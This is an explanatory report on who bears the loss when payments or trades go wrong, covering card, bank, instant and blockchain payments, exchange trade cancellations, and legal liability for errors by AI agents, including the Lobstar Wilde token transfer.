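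Instant payment systems are even closer to a blockchain. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, launched RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve launched FedNow in 2023. Both deliver money within seconds at any hour, and the payment is then final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank can refuse. A firm whose agent sends $250,000 to a stranger through FedNow is therefore in much the same position as one whose agent sends 250,000 USDC, though it has the important advantage that a bank has checked the recipient's identity.

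A bank may have to refund a customer even when the payment is final. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* confirm that Regulation E covers payments between individuals, including those where the sender's bank pushes the money out. If a thief uses stolen login details to send such a payment, the customer's bank must refund the customer within the regulation's limits, even if it cannot retrieve the money.

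### Reimbursement for fraud in the United Kingdom

The UK has extended compensation to victims of *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for instance by posing as a builder whose invoice is due. The ordinary rules on unauthorised payments do not cover these transfers because the victim authorised them. UK customers lost about £450 million this way in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

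Since 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse fraud victims who paid by Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system. The Bank of England has applied similar rules to CHAPS, which handles large transfers. Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim up to 85,000 pounds within 13 months of the last payment. The sending bank normally has five business days to repay the victim, can deduct up to 100 pounds, and recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money. It can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. In the scheme's first nine months, to June 2025, victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost in the cases it covered, according to the regulator.

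The scheme covers only fraud, so someone who mistypes an account number or pays a real builder twice cannot claim, however obvious the mistake. Coyle points out in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that banks must make reasonable efforts to recover a payment that went astray because of a wrong account identifier. Under the industry's procedure, the sender's bank contacts the recipient's bank within two working days, and the money normally comes back within 20 working days if the recipient does not dispute the claim. If the recipient objects, the sender may have to sue.

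A payer who made an honest mistake therefore has quite different prospects depending on how the money moved:

| Payment | Time limit | What the payer can do about their own mistake | Who pays if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | 60 days from the statement by law; usually 120 days under network rules | Ask the merchant for a refund | Merchant |
| US consumer bank transfer | 60 days from the statement | Ask the recipient; Regulation E gives no right to a correction | Recipient |
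| ACH payment by a business | Five banking days after settlement | Reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong recipient | Recipient, if the money is still in the account |
| US wire | Free cancellation only before the bank acts | Request a recall | Recipient, usually by consent |
| FedNow or RTP | None after settlement | Request a return | Recipient, by consent |
| UK Faster Payments | No fixed limit, but recovery is likelier early on | Ask the bank to contact the recipient's bank | Recipient, unless they dispute the claim |

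### Citibank, Revlon and the law of mistaken payments

When the payment system offers no remedy, the payer can still go to court. A well-known recent case began on 11 August 2020, when Citibank meant to send about 7.8 million dollars in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company whose loan it administered. It instead sent them nearly 900 million dollars, the whole amount Revlon owed them, mostly from Citibank's own money. Staff had to fill in three fields in the software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they filled in only one, and three people approved the payment.

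Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and sent recall requests. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about 500 million dollars. No authority could cancel the payment the way a stock exchange can cancel a trade at an obviously wrong price, so Citibank sued.

The general rule favoured Citibank. *Restitution*, the branch of law that makes people give back benefits they have no right to keep, normally lets a payer recover a mistaken payment even if the payer was careless. But under a New York exception called *discharge for value*, a creditor who receives money that a debtor owes them can keep it if they did not know about the mistake and did nothing to cause it. Revlon did owe its lenders the money. In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, let them keep it. He decided that they had reasonably believed the payment was intentional, partly because a large bank was so unlikely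 to make an error of this size.

The appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made enquiries. The loan agreement required notice before an early repayment, and none had come. Revlon's finances were also so poor that its debt traded at a fraction of its face value. The court added that the exception applied only to debts already due, and this loan had three years left to run. The remaining lenders returned the money more than two years after the error, by which time Revlon had gone into bankruptcy.

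The appeal confirms that a recipient who should have noticed a mistake may have to return the money. An agent's large overpayments would often meet that test. A seller who lists a file at 25 cents and receives 25 dollars has good reason to suspect an error, and nobody owes the seller the other 24.75 dollars. If the error was instead a purchase the agent was authorised to make, the principal first has to find a legal reason to set aside a contract that the seller has performed.

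Recovering the money was expensive for Citibank even though it was in the right. The dispute was over hundreds of millions of dollars, and the defendants were professional investors bound to obey the court's orders. The law of restitution also applies to stablecoins, but few agent errors involve defendants of this kind.

### Bringing the same claim against an anonymous wallet

A smaller case shows why knowing the recipient matters. In May 2021 the exchange Crypto.com tried to refund 100 Australian dollars to a customer in Melbourne, but someone entered an account number in the amount field and sent about 10.5 million. The exchange did not notice until an audit seven months later. Because it knew who had received the payment, it could still obtain court orders against the customer and against a relative who owned a house the customer had bought with some of the money.

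Someone who sends USDC to a mistyped address has an equally good legal claim but doesn't know whom to sue. Courts have let some claimants sue unknown defendants. In 2022 a New York court allowed LCX, an exchange that had lost money to hackers, to serve legal papers by sending a token to the defendants' wallet. But this does not identify the wallet's owner, and the claimant also needs to know which country's courts have power over the defendant.

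A court judgment does not change the ledger. A court can order an exchange to hand over money the recipient keeps there, or order Circle to freeze the USDC, but it cannot sign a transfer from a private wallet. A recipient who spent the money in good faith before learning of the mistake may also have a defence called *change of position*, which reduces or removes the duty to repay. The claimant must pay for tracing and lawyers before knowing whether any money can be recovered, so even a loss of 25,000 dollars is rarely worth pursuing.

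### Whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised

When an agent pays by card or bank transfer, its principal can try to recover the money under the rules above. The most valuable claim would be that the payment was unauthorised, since the bank would then have to refund most of it.

Under US rules, a principal who gave an agent access to an account has little room to claim that the agent's payments were unauthorized. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation Z says that if a cardholder lends a card to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, who then exceeds the permission given, the cardholder is liable for the purchases until they tell the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary on Regulation E makes the consumer "fully liable" in the same situation.

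Both passages were written with people in mind. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* argues that agents break a long-standing assumption of consumer finance law, that a person initiates the transaction. A principal who claimed that the passages do not apply because software is not "a person" would probably hurt their own case, because Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiated. If the agent is not a person, the natural conclusion is that the consumer made the payment using software.

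For this reason, Goodwin regards the question of liability between a user and their bank as largely settled. Someone who hands over credentials, whether to a human or an AI, is responsible for what follows unless they had already told the bank they were withdrawing permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. Withdrawing permission stops further purchases by an agent but does not undo the one that alerted the user.

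Credit cards leave slightly more room to dispute an agent's payment, because under Regulation Z the cardholder's liability depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or *apparent* authority. Apparent authority means that the principal's conduct gave others good reason to believe the agent had permission. Suppose an agent's payment request carries a signed limit of 200 pounds and the agent buys something for 202. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes of a meeting in June, raises this case without resolving it. A merchant that could read the limit would struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have permission for the extra two pounds.

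### Billing errors and contracts that software makes

A principal who cannot call a purchase unauthorised may still dispute it as a billing error, on the ground that they did not accept the goods. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stanford Law School) gives the example of a shopping agent that orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Regulation Z covers delivery of the wrong quantity, but the shop sent the quantity the agent ordered. The principal could refuse the parcel and claim not to have accepted the goods. But the CFPB's example of such a refusal involves goods that did not comply with the contract, and these mugs did comply. The argument is even weaker for a data file, because the agent may have downloaded and used the file before the principal knew about it.

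Goodwin still expects consumers to try, because someone who dislikes an agent's choice has an incentive to call it a failure of delivery. In practice, merchants would bear the cost, and those with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

Another possible route is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law in force in 49 states. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of certain mistakes in automated transactions if the other side's software gave no chance to prevent or correct them. Stern and Greenwood see this as a way for customers to reverse what their shopping agents do, and they stress that the company providing the agent cannot remove the right by contract. They advise providers to let users review and correct purchases before they become final. They acknowledge that the provision is largely untested and that nobody knows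 how long a reasonable review period would be.

The wording of section 10 makes that reading doubtful for many agent errors. The section covers a mistake that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, such as a shopper typing 100 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website. If the shopper asks for one mug and the shopper's own agent orders 100, the individual has made no mistake. The reading works better if the agent legally belongs to the company that provides it and the user's mistake was in the instruction. Firms cannot use this right. The individual must also notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The last two conditions are difficult to meet for information that someone has already read.

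Ordinary contract law offers a last possibility. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. In American law, a mistake by one side can release that side from a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a serious effect and was not a risk that side had accepted. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. A hotel in France normally has no reason to suspect a mistake. The customer's case would be stronger if the agent left a note about the conference in Texas. It is an open question whether people who use agents accept the risk of such mistakes simply because agents are known to make them.

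### Who bears an authorised error

Lawyers largely agree that the principal's bank does not have to pay for an authorised error, but they disagree about whether the company that provides the agent does.

Goodwin thinks this is where the real risk lies. Where legislation doesn't cover a dispute, courts would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any sensible instruction to book a flight implies that the passenger can catch the connection. The provider could answer that it followed the instructions. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a bleaker view from a group of researchers. They consider an agent that is supposed to exchange 10,000 US dollars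 for Canadian dollars but loses the money on an unauthorised leveraged bet, and they argue that at present nobody has to repay the user.

Participants in Clifford Chance's meeting were also divided. Several thought the law had already dealt with similar problems in automated trading, and that liability is fairly clear when a consumer sets the agent's limits in advance. Others pointed out that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. They expected lawsuits soon, including some over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing a user's goal.

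UK law doesn't clearly fill the gap. Coyle explains that consumers normally authorise a payment when they authenticate it, for instance with a PIN or fingerprint, even if an AI chose the goods. If the agent chose badly, the consumer may have a claim against its provider for performing a service poorly. The usual remedies are to repeat the service or reduce its price, which Coyle considers often inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software, but not a purely financial loss from a mistaken payment.

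Until courts decide some of these cases, the terms of service that providers write will often determine the result. Better records would make disputes easier to settle without changing who pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, produces signed records of what the user allowed and what the agent bought, but Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, notes that it does not determine who bears the loss. Luitel also describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider can each hold accurate records that don't connect the charge to that instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require records that connect across companies.

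In April 2026, American Express promised in *The next generation of commerce* that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered and must send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. If the company keeps the promise as written, customers would have a process designed to undo an agent's honest mistakes. The process depends on the company knowing what the customer asked for, information that a blockchain's validators lack.

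Stablecoin users have no equivalent in federal law. Regulation E imposes duties on a financial institution that holds the consumer's account, or that issues a means of access and agrees to provide transfers. A wallet whose owner holds the keys may involve no such institution. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have extended the regulation to some stablecoin payments and wallets, but it withdrew the proposal that May. A principal could still persuade a court that UETA or the law of mistake cancels an agent's purchase, and the seller would then owe a refund. The principal could collect that refund through a chargeback if the payment was made by card, but after a blockchain payment the seller would have to sign a new transfer, or the principal would have to find something else the seller owns that a court can reach.

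## How exchanges cancel mistaken trades

A stock exchange can cancel a trade without a new signature from either side. In the United States, shares and money normally change hands one business day after a trade, so an exchange that acts within that day can remove the trade from its records before settlement. Traders call this a *trade bust*. It is available only for certain kinds of mistake, and it can hurt the party that did not make the mistake.

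### The clearly erroneous rules

US exchanges have nearly identical rules for "clearly erroneous" trades. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a matching rule for off-exchange trades in listed shares, which include many small investors' trades.

The 2014 text of NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions* sets out the usual procedure. A member firm must ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why it believes the trade was an error. Investors cannot apply themselves and must persuade their broker to do it. The exchange notifies the firm on the other side, and an exchange officer compares the trade's price with a *reference price*, normally the share's last sale price on any market before the disputed trade. Nasdaq (2022) generally requires its official to decide within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before regular trading opens the next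 day. Under the NYSE text, a firm that disagrees with the decision has another 30 minutes to appeal to a panel that includes two representatives of other member firms.

NYSE defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, including the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. The officer's decision, however, depends mainly on how far the price was from the reference price. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* gives these thresholds:

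| Reference price or event | Regular hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and an agent buys it at 8 a.m. for $44.50. The price is 11.25 per cent above the reference price, so the trade qualifies for cancellation. At $43 the difference would be 7.5 per cent, and the trade would normally stand.

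The thresholds for regular hours now apply to very few trades. Since October 2022, exchanges have let almost every daytime trade stand if it took place within the *price bands*, limits that stop trades too far from the recent price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the change. Its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) explains that firms wanted more certainty about which trades would stand. Officers can still review trades in securities without bands, trades that a technical fault let through outside the bands, trades made during a halt, and some trades whose reference price was wrong.

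### Price bands and trading pauses

The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the system with FINRA, describes how the bands work. Computers average the prices of a share's trades over the previous five minutes and set limits a fixed percentage above and below that average. For most of the day, the limit is 5 per cent for large companies' shares priced above $3 and 10 per cent for most smaller companies' shares. A large company's share with an average price of $25 can usually trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The limits move when the average changes by at least 1 per cent.

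Sometimes a price moves for a good reason, such as a takeover bid, and the bands would block honest trades. If the highest bid rises to the upper limit, or the lowest offer falls to the lower one, and nobody trades with or withdraws that quote within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Quotes reached the limits this way 97,195 times in 2025 and led to 10,763 pauses.

A price band prevents an agent from paying $250 for a $25 share, so no trade has to be reversed. It does not limit quantity. An agent that should buy 100 shares at $25 but buys 10,000 spends $250,000 instead of $2,500. Every share may trade within the band, in which case the exchange will not cancel the purchase.

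The principal can also sell the extra 9,900 shares. If the price has fallen by ten cents, the mistake costs $990 plus trading costs. A mistaken payment can cost the whole amount, but a mistaken purchase of something that many people trade, including a token with many buyers on a blockchain, usually costs only the difference between the purchase price and the sale price.

Exchanges are extending their hours, so price bands also have to work at night. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on 6 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets overnight bands of 20 per cent for most shares, with no automatic pauses. A share that closed at $100 could therefore trade between $80 and $120. FINRA's threshold for such a share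 outside regular hours is 6 per cent, so a purchase at $107 would be within the band but might still qualify for cancellation. But an agent can trade all night, and a principal who discovers the mistake in the morning has probably missed the 30-minute deadline.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

US markets had no such bands on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. A fund manager was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling speed by the amount of trading in the market, regardless of price. Its sales set off more trading among automated firms, so it sold faster. As prices fell, many firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew, and orders to sell at any price were filled at whatever bids were left. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent, while shares in a few others sold for $100,000. Most prices recovered within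 about 20 minutes.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before that period. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. For a share that had been trading at $40, the rule covered sales at $16 or less. An investor who sold at $16.10 could not get the share back and lost almost $24.

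The exchanges chose 60 per cent after the event, so nobody trading that afternoon could know which trades would stand. If a firm bought a share for $10 and resold it for $38, the exchange could cancel the purchase but not the sale, leaving the firm owing a share it no longer had. In the official investigation, firms told the regulators this uncertainty affected their willingness to trade. The exchanges replaced much of their officers' discretion with fixed thresholds in September 2010, and adopted price bands to prevent a repeat.

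### Knight Capital

Those fixed thresholds were in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that handled certain orders. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a program that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That program no longer tracked whether it had already filled an order, so it kept trading. An autonomous agent makes a similar error when it receives no confirmation of a payment and pays again.

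While handling 212 customer orders, the server made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold more than $3 billion of shares it did not own. It could close these positions by trading, but they were so large that doing so was very expensive.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30 per cent from the day's opening. Knight had not intended any of the millions of trades, but most took place at ordinary prices, and the other firms had no reason to think anything was wrong. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and another trading firm took it over the following year.

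The size of the error made cancellation harder. If Knight's software had disrupted only four securities priced above $50, a price difference of 3 per cent could have been enough to cancel the trades. For 20 or more securities, the threshold was 30 per cent because, according to the exchanges' rules, "immediate finality is necessary" to keep the market orderly when so many trades are involved. Cancelling all of Knight's trades would have disrupted thousands of firms that had since sold the same shares or made offsetting trades.

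An agent that makes the same mistake across many markets would likely be treated similarly. Exchanges cancel trades because the price was absurd, which an officer can check in minutes. Checking whether a firm intended a trade would require an investigation, and firms would have an incentive to call any losing trade a mistake.

### What a cancellation costs the other side

Cancelling trades can be costly to people who made no error, as happened at the London Metal Exchange (LME) in 2022. In the early hours of 8 March, the price of nickel more than doubled to over $100,000 a tonne. A Chinese producer and others had bet heavily on a lower price and faced enormous losses. The LME calculated that it would have to demand about $19.7 billion in extra security from the firms that used its clearing house, and expected several of them to fail. It suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled all the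 nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

Those buyers and sellers had meant to trade. The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street had both sold at the high prices, and they sued the LME for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The courts held that the LME's rules gave it a wide power to cancel trades, that it had used the power rationally in an emergency, and that it had no duty to consult the affected traders first.

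The LME's case is extreme because the exchange acted to protect the whole market, not to correct a slip, but it is still a fair example of what any bust involves. The exchange takes a contract away from someone who was entitled to rely on it, and a trader who had used that contract to offset a purchase elsewhere is left with only the purchase. A merchant can at least contest a card chargeback. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million, partly because junior staff on duty that night had switched off its price bands, a safeguard that would not have harmed anyone's completed trades.

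### A $50 million swap on Ethereum

On-chain trades settle as soon as they happen, which leaves no time in between for anyone to cancel them. In a *swap*, a single transaction takes one token from the trader and delivers another. Many swaps go through a *liquidity pool*, a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets its price based on how much of each it holds.

On 12 March 2026 a user spent about $50 million in USDT to buy AAVE, a token of the lending service Aave. Kulechov (2026), Aave's founder, wrote in a statement that day that the user had accepted a price warning by ticking a box on a phone, and had received 324 AAVE. Those tokens were worth roughly $36,000, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems*. The user had paid about $155,000 per token, some 1,400 times its value.

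The pool at the end of the route explains the price. ForkLog (2026) reports that the order was first changed into ether and then went through a pool with only $73,000 in it. The simplest kind of pool keeps the product of its two holdings constant. If it holds x of one token and y of another, a trader who pays in an amount a receives

y × a / (x + a)

With $36,500 on each side of the pool, a $1,000 order would return about $973 worth of AAVE, before fees. An order can't take out more than the pool holds, so a $50.4 million order would return about $36,470 worth, close to what the user got. Afterwards the pool held a great deal of ether and almost no AAVE, so the next traders to bring AAVE could take out ether at a tiny fraction of its value.

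Aave and CoW Swap, the service that found the route, disagreed about the cause. Aave blamed a market with too little AAVE for sale. CoW Swap reported faults of its own, including an outdated limit on network fees that made its system reject better quotes. The trading program with the best offer also won two auctions for the order but failed to carry out the trade either time.

Neither company could reverse the swap. Kulechov first planned to return about $600,000 in fees, but Aave later corrected the figure to $110,368, or about 0.2 per cent of what the user had paid. When ForkLog reported this, the user had not yet come forward to collect the money.

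On a US stock exchange during regular hours, price bands would have blocked this order long before the price reached 1,400 times the market level. Aave has since added a similar safeguard that by default blocks any swap that would move the price by more than 25 per cent. Users can switch it off in the settings, and it protects only those who trade through Aave. The published accounts contain no evidence that an AI agent placed the order, but an agent could accept the same warning just as easily.

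### What brokerages promise customers who use agents

Several US trading platforms began letting customers connect AI agents in 2026. The brokerage Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, compared with 27.7 million customers. Some customers with agent accounts appeared to use their agents mainly for research.

Robinhood accepts no responsibility for what the agents do. Its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that agents can make errors and misinterpret instructions, and that the customer assumes "all risk" for their trades. Its launch announcement adds that Robinhood does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents (Robinhood, 2026).

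Finder, a consumer-finance site, compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. They differ more in how much of the customer's money an agent can reach. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade, and Coinbase lets customers cap the size of trades. Webull connects agents to the customer's main account, and its disclosures do not describe a separate one.

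The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, if a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. If an agent buys the wrong share at a solvent brokerage, no assets are missing, because the customer's account holds what the agent bought. SIPC does not cover a fall in the share's value or losses from bad advice.

A Robinhood customer whose agent buys the wrong company's shares at the market price therefore cannot claim on the insurance and has no grounds to have the trade canceled, so the practical course is to sell the shares. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the trading decision, and whether a brokerage still has its duties to the customer when someone else's AI places the order. Finder had found no public reply when it published its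 comparison.

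## One agent error followed step by step: the Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $320 worth of a cryptocurrency token and instead gave away its whole holding, about 52 million tokens with a paper value of up to $450,000. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares can sell them, but Lobstar Wilde got nothing in return that could be sold. Its creator published an account of the cause, which makes it possible to trace the error from its origin to the loss and then work out what would have happened in other payment systems.

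Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February that he had given it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million. The agent had its own account on X and could trade and send tokens without asking him. SolanaFloor also reports that Pash advised developers to give agents a personality and motives and to avoid telling them what not to do.

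Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They gave its wallet 5 per cent of the supply and arranged for the wallet to receive a fee from trades. When people asked the agent for money on X, it would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them and post a mocking comment.

### The crash and the restart

Pash, who writes online as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. On the morning of 22 February he found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. Its language model provider rejected any request containing a tool name longer than 200 characters, and one such name had somehow got into the agent's conversation. Every new request included the message with that name, so every one failed.

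To guard against memory loss, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to files when a conversation nears the model's maximum length, then replaces the older messages with a summary. A crash does not start this process, and Pash could not start it manually because writing the summary requires a working model.

He therefore opened a new session. The agent still had its notes and the files that described its personality and tools. It no longer had the conversation in which it had learned that its wallet held the strangers' gift, and it had never written this down. Pash told it to catch up by reading its earlier conversations, and it resumed paying strangers without relearning the size of its balance.

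Pash says that the knowledge existed only in the lost session, but also that the agent read the old transcripts and saw its own purchases and transfers there. Those transcripts may well have contained a balance, which the agent would then have overlooked. The agent could also have looked up its balance on the ledger at any time.

Later that day an X user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, claiming that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance. It saw about 52 million tokens, mistook that figure for the amount it had just bought, and sent all of them. HodlFM reports that the transfer happened at 4:32 p.m. UTC.

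To find out how many tokens it had bought, the agent needed to subtract its balance before the purchase from its balance afterwards. Reading only the later balance gives the right answer if the wallet held none of the token beforehand, so the shortcut can work many times before it fails. Based on token values in news reports, $320 would have bought between 38,000 and 67,000 tokens, so more than 99.8 per cent of what the agent sent came from the forgotten gift.

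Pash says the story about the uncle was made up, but it can explain only the $320. The rest was the agent's own error. The wallet showed the correct balance, and the transfer moved exactly the number of tokens the agent specified.

### A misplaced decimal?

Before Pash published his account, an X user called Branch proposed another explanation, which HodlFM reproduces. Branch thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had sent 1,000 times as many because of a decimal error. Software that treated a six-decimal token as having nine decimals would produce that error.

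Branch wrote that LOBSTAR has six decimals and USDC has nine, but the USDC figure is wrong. SOL does have nine, so the theory still works if Branch confused USDC with SOL.

The larger problem with the idea of a thousandfold error is that the transfer emptied the agent's holding. ChainCatcher gives the exact amount as 52,439,283 tokens. An amount 1,000 times too large would normally have exceeded the balance, causing the transfer to fail, or fallen short of it, leaving some tokens behind. Matching the balance would be a remarkable coincidence. Pash's explanation, that the agent mistook its balance for its purchase, accounts for why it sent everything. The size of the balance also makes sense, since 5 per cent of LOBSTAR's supply of about a billion tokens is 50 million.

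The supposed target of 52,439 tokens adds little support, because it is the amount sent divided by 1,000. It falls within the range that $320 could have bought, but the price was moving so quickly that many other figures do too.

The evidence therefore favours Pash's account, although nobody else has published the agent's logs. He also admits that he knew how sessions lose their memory and still failed to prevent it. Better wallet software could fix a decimal error, which is a fault in converting one number. The error Pash describes would be harder to fix in the wallet because the amount was a real balance that the agent misunderstood.

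Other accounts give different causes. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* treats the 52,439 tokens as the intended amount, and ChainCatcher combines the decimal error with the memory loss. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the transfer to a misread request, but its summary is AI-generated. Pash says the agent understood the request correctly.

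They also disagree on how much the agent meant to give. Pash values 4 SOL at $320 and Branch at $366, while the agent wrote afterwards that it had been trying to send "four dollars". The last figure looks like a slip or a joke, because the agent had just spent about $300 on tokens for the purpose.

### What the transfer cost

The tokens' reported value also varies. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, cites the $441,788 shown with the transaction, which Pash rounds up to $450,000. The agent put it at "a quarter million dollars", and Minfin's *Торговый ИИ-бот случайно перевел пользователю токены на $250 000* (2026), relaying a report by The Block, gives about the same. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, which changed a lot that day.

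The recipient got nothing like either amount. About 15 minutes after the transfer, they sold all the tokens for about $40,000, or between 9 and 16 cents for each dollar of reported value. As in the $50 million Aave swap, the order was far too big for the market. If the tokens were worth V at the going price and the sale raised R, a simple liquidity pool must have held this much on the other side:

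R / (1 − R/V)

With R at $40,000 and V at either $250,000 or $441,788, the pool held only about $44,000 to $48,000. This estimate is rough because other people were trading at the same time, but it shows why nobody could have sold the tokens for hundreds of thousands of dollars in one trade.

A more patient seller could have received more for the tokens. The sale cut LOBSTAR's total market value to about $600,000, according to HodlFM, but the value soon rebounded to more than $8 million as the story spread. CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* records a peak of about 1.5 cents per token on 23 February, which would have valued the 52 million tokens at about $804,000. Four months later, the price was about 0.03 cents, and the same tokens were worth about $17,000. Solana Compass' *Lobstar (Lobstar) Coin Price* lists a lower price for what appears to be the same token, which would value the 52 million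 tokens at about $2,000.

The best estimate of the direct loss is therefore about $40,000, the only sum that anyone is known to have received for the tokens. The tokens had been a gift, so even that was not Pash's money. The agent's post about the mistake drew thousands of likes, more people traded LOBSTAR, and fees from the trades went into the wallet. Pash writes that the wallet, which had held $50,000 three days earlier, now held more than $300,000. He does not say how much of this was in LOBSTAR, which later lost nearly all its value.

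Other people bore some of the cost. Anyone who sold LOBSTAR just after the recipient's sale got a much lower price than they would have an hour earlier, and anyone who bought near the peak and held on lost about 98 per cent within four months. Pash was lucky to earn trading fees from the publicity, which an ordinary business could not expect if its agent gave away $40,000.

The profit made some people suspect that Pash had staged the mistake to promote the token. Godbole quotes an X user who pointed out that the recipient sold quickly and sent the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. That is weak evidence, because a stranger would also have good reason to sell at once and move the money to their main wallet. HodlFM found no public confirmation of a stunt, but nobody can rule one out from the ledger, and the only detailed account of the agent's session comes from Pash.

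### The same error by card

The transfer became final within seconds, and nothing on Solana could have returned the tokens. Strangers had created LOBSTAR, so Pash had no company like Circle to ask for a freeze. The recipient had sold everything within about 15 minutes.

Suppose the agent had kept its money in dollars. Its account contains a forgotten gift of $440,000. It sets aside another $320 for the stranger, checks the balance and tries to pay the whole $440,320.

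The error would probably not have occurred with a card payment. The recipient of a card payment normally sets the amount, so a request for $320 would have led to a charge of $320, even if the agent had the wrong figure for its balance. The agent could have overpaid only by entering the amount itself, for instance on a donation page. The card's issuer would then almost certainly have declined a charge of $440,320 because it exceeded the credit limit.

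A smaller overpayment, such as $5,000, could have gone through. Pash would then have had little ground for a chargeback, because the page charged the amount the agent entered. He would have had to ask the recipient for a refund. American Express's later promise to cover agents' errors might have helped if he and his agent had qualified.

### The same error by bank transfer

The transfer happened late on a Sunday morning, New York time, when neither Fedwire nor the ACH network was settling payments. A wire order would have waited at Pash's bank until at least that evening. He learned of the mistake the same day, when people on X began tagging him, so he could probably have cancelled the wire at no cost before the bank sent it.

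An ACH payment would also have been slow enough to stop or reverse. If Pash had paid from a business account, he could have reversed the payment because the amount was wrong, unless the recipient had already emptied the account.

An instant payment through FedNow or RTP would have been the closest equivalent to the Solana transfer. Both systems run on Sundays, so the stranger would have had the money at once. Many banks limit how much a customer can send this way, and a limit of a few thousand dollars would have stopped the payment. Without such a limit, Pash's bank could only have asked for the money back.

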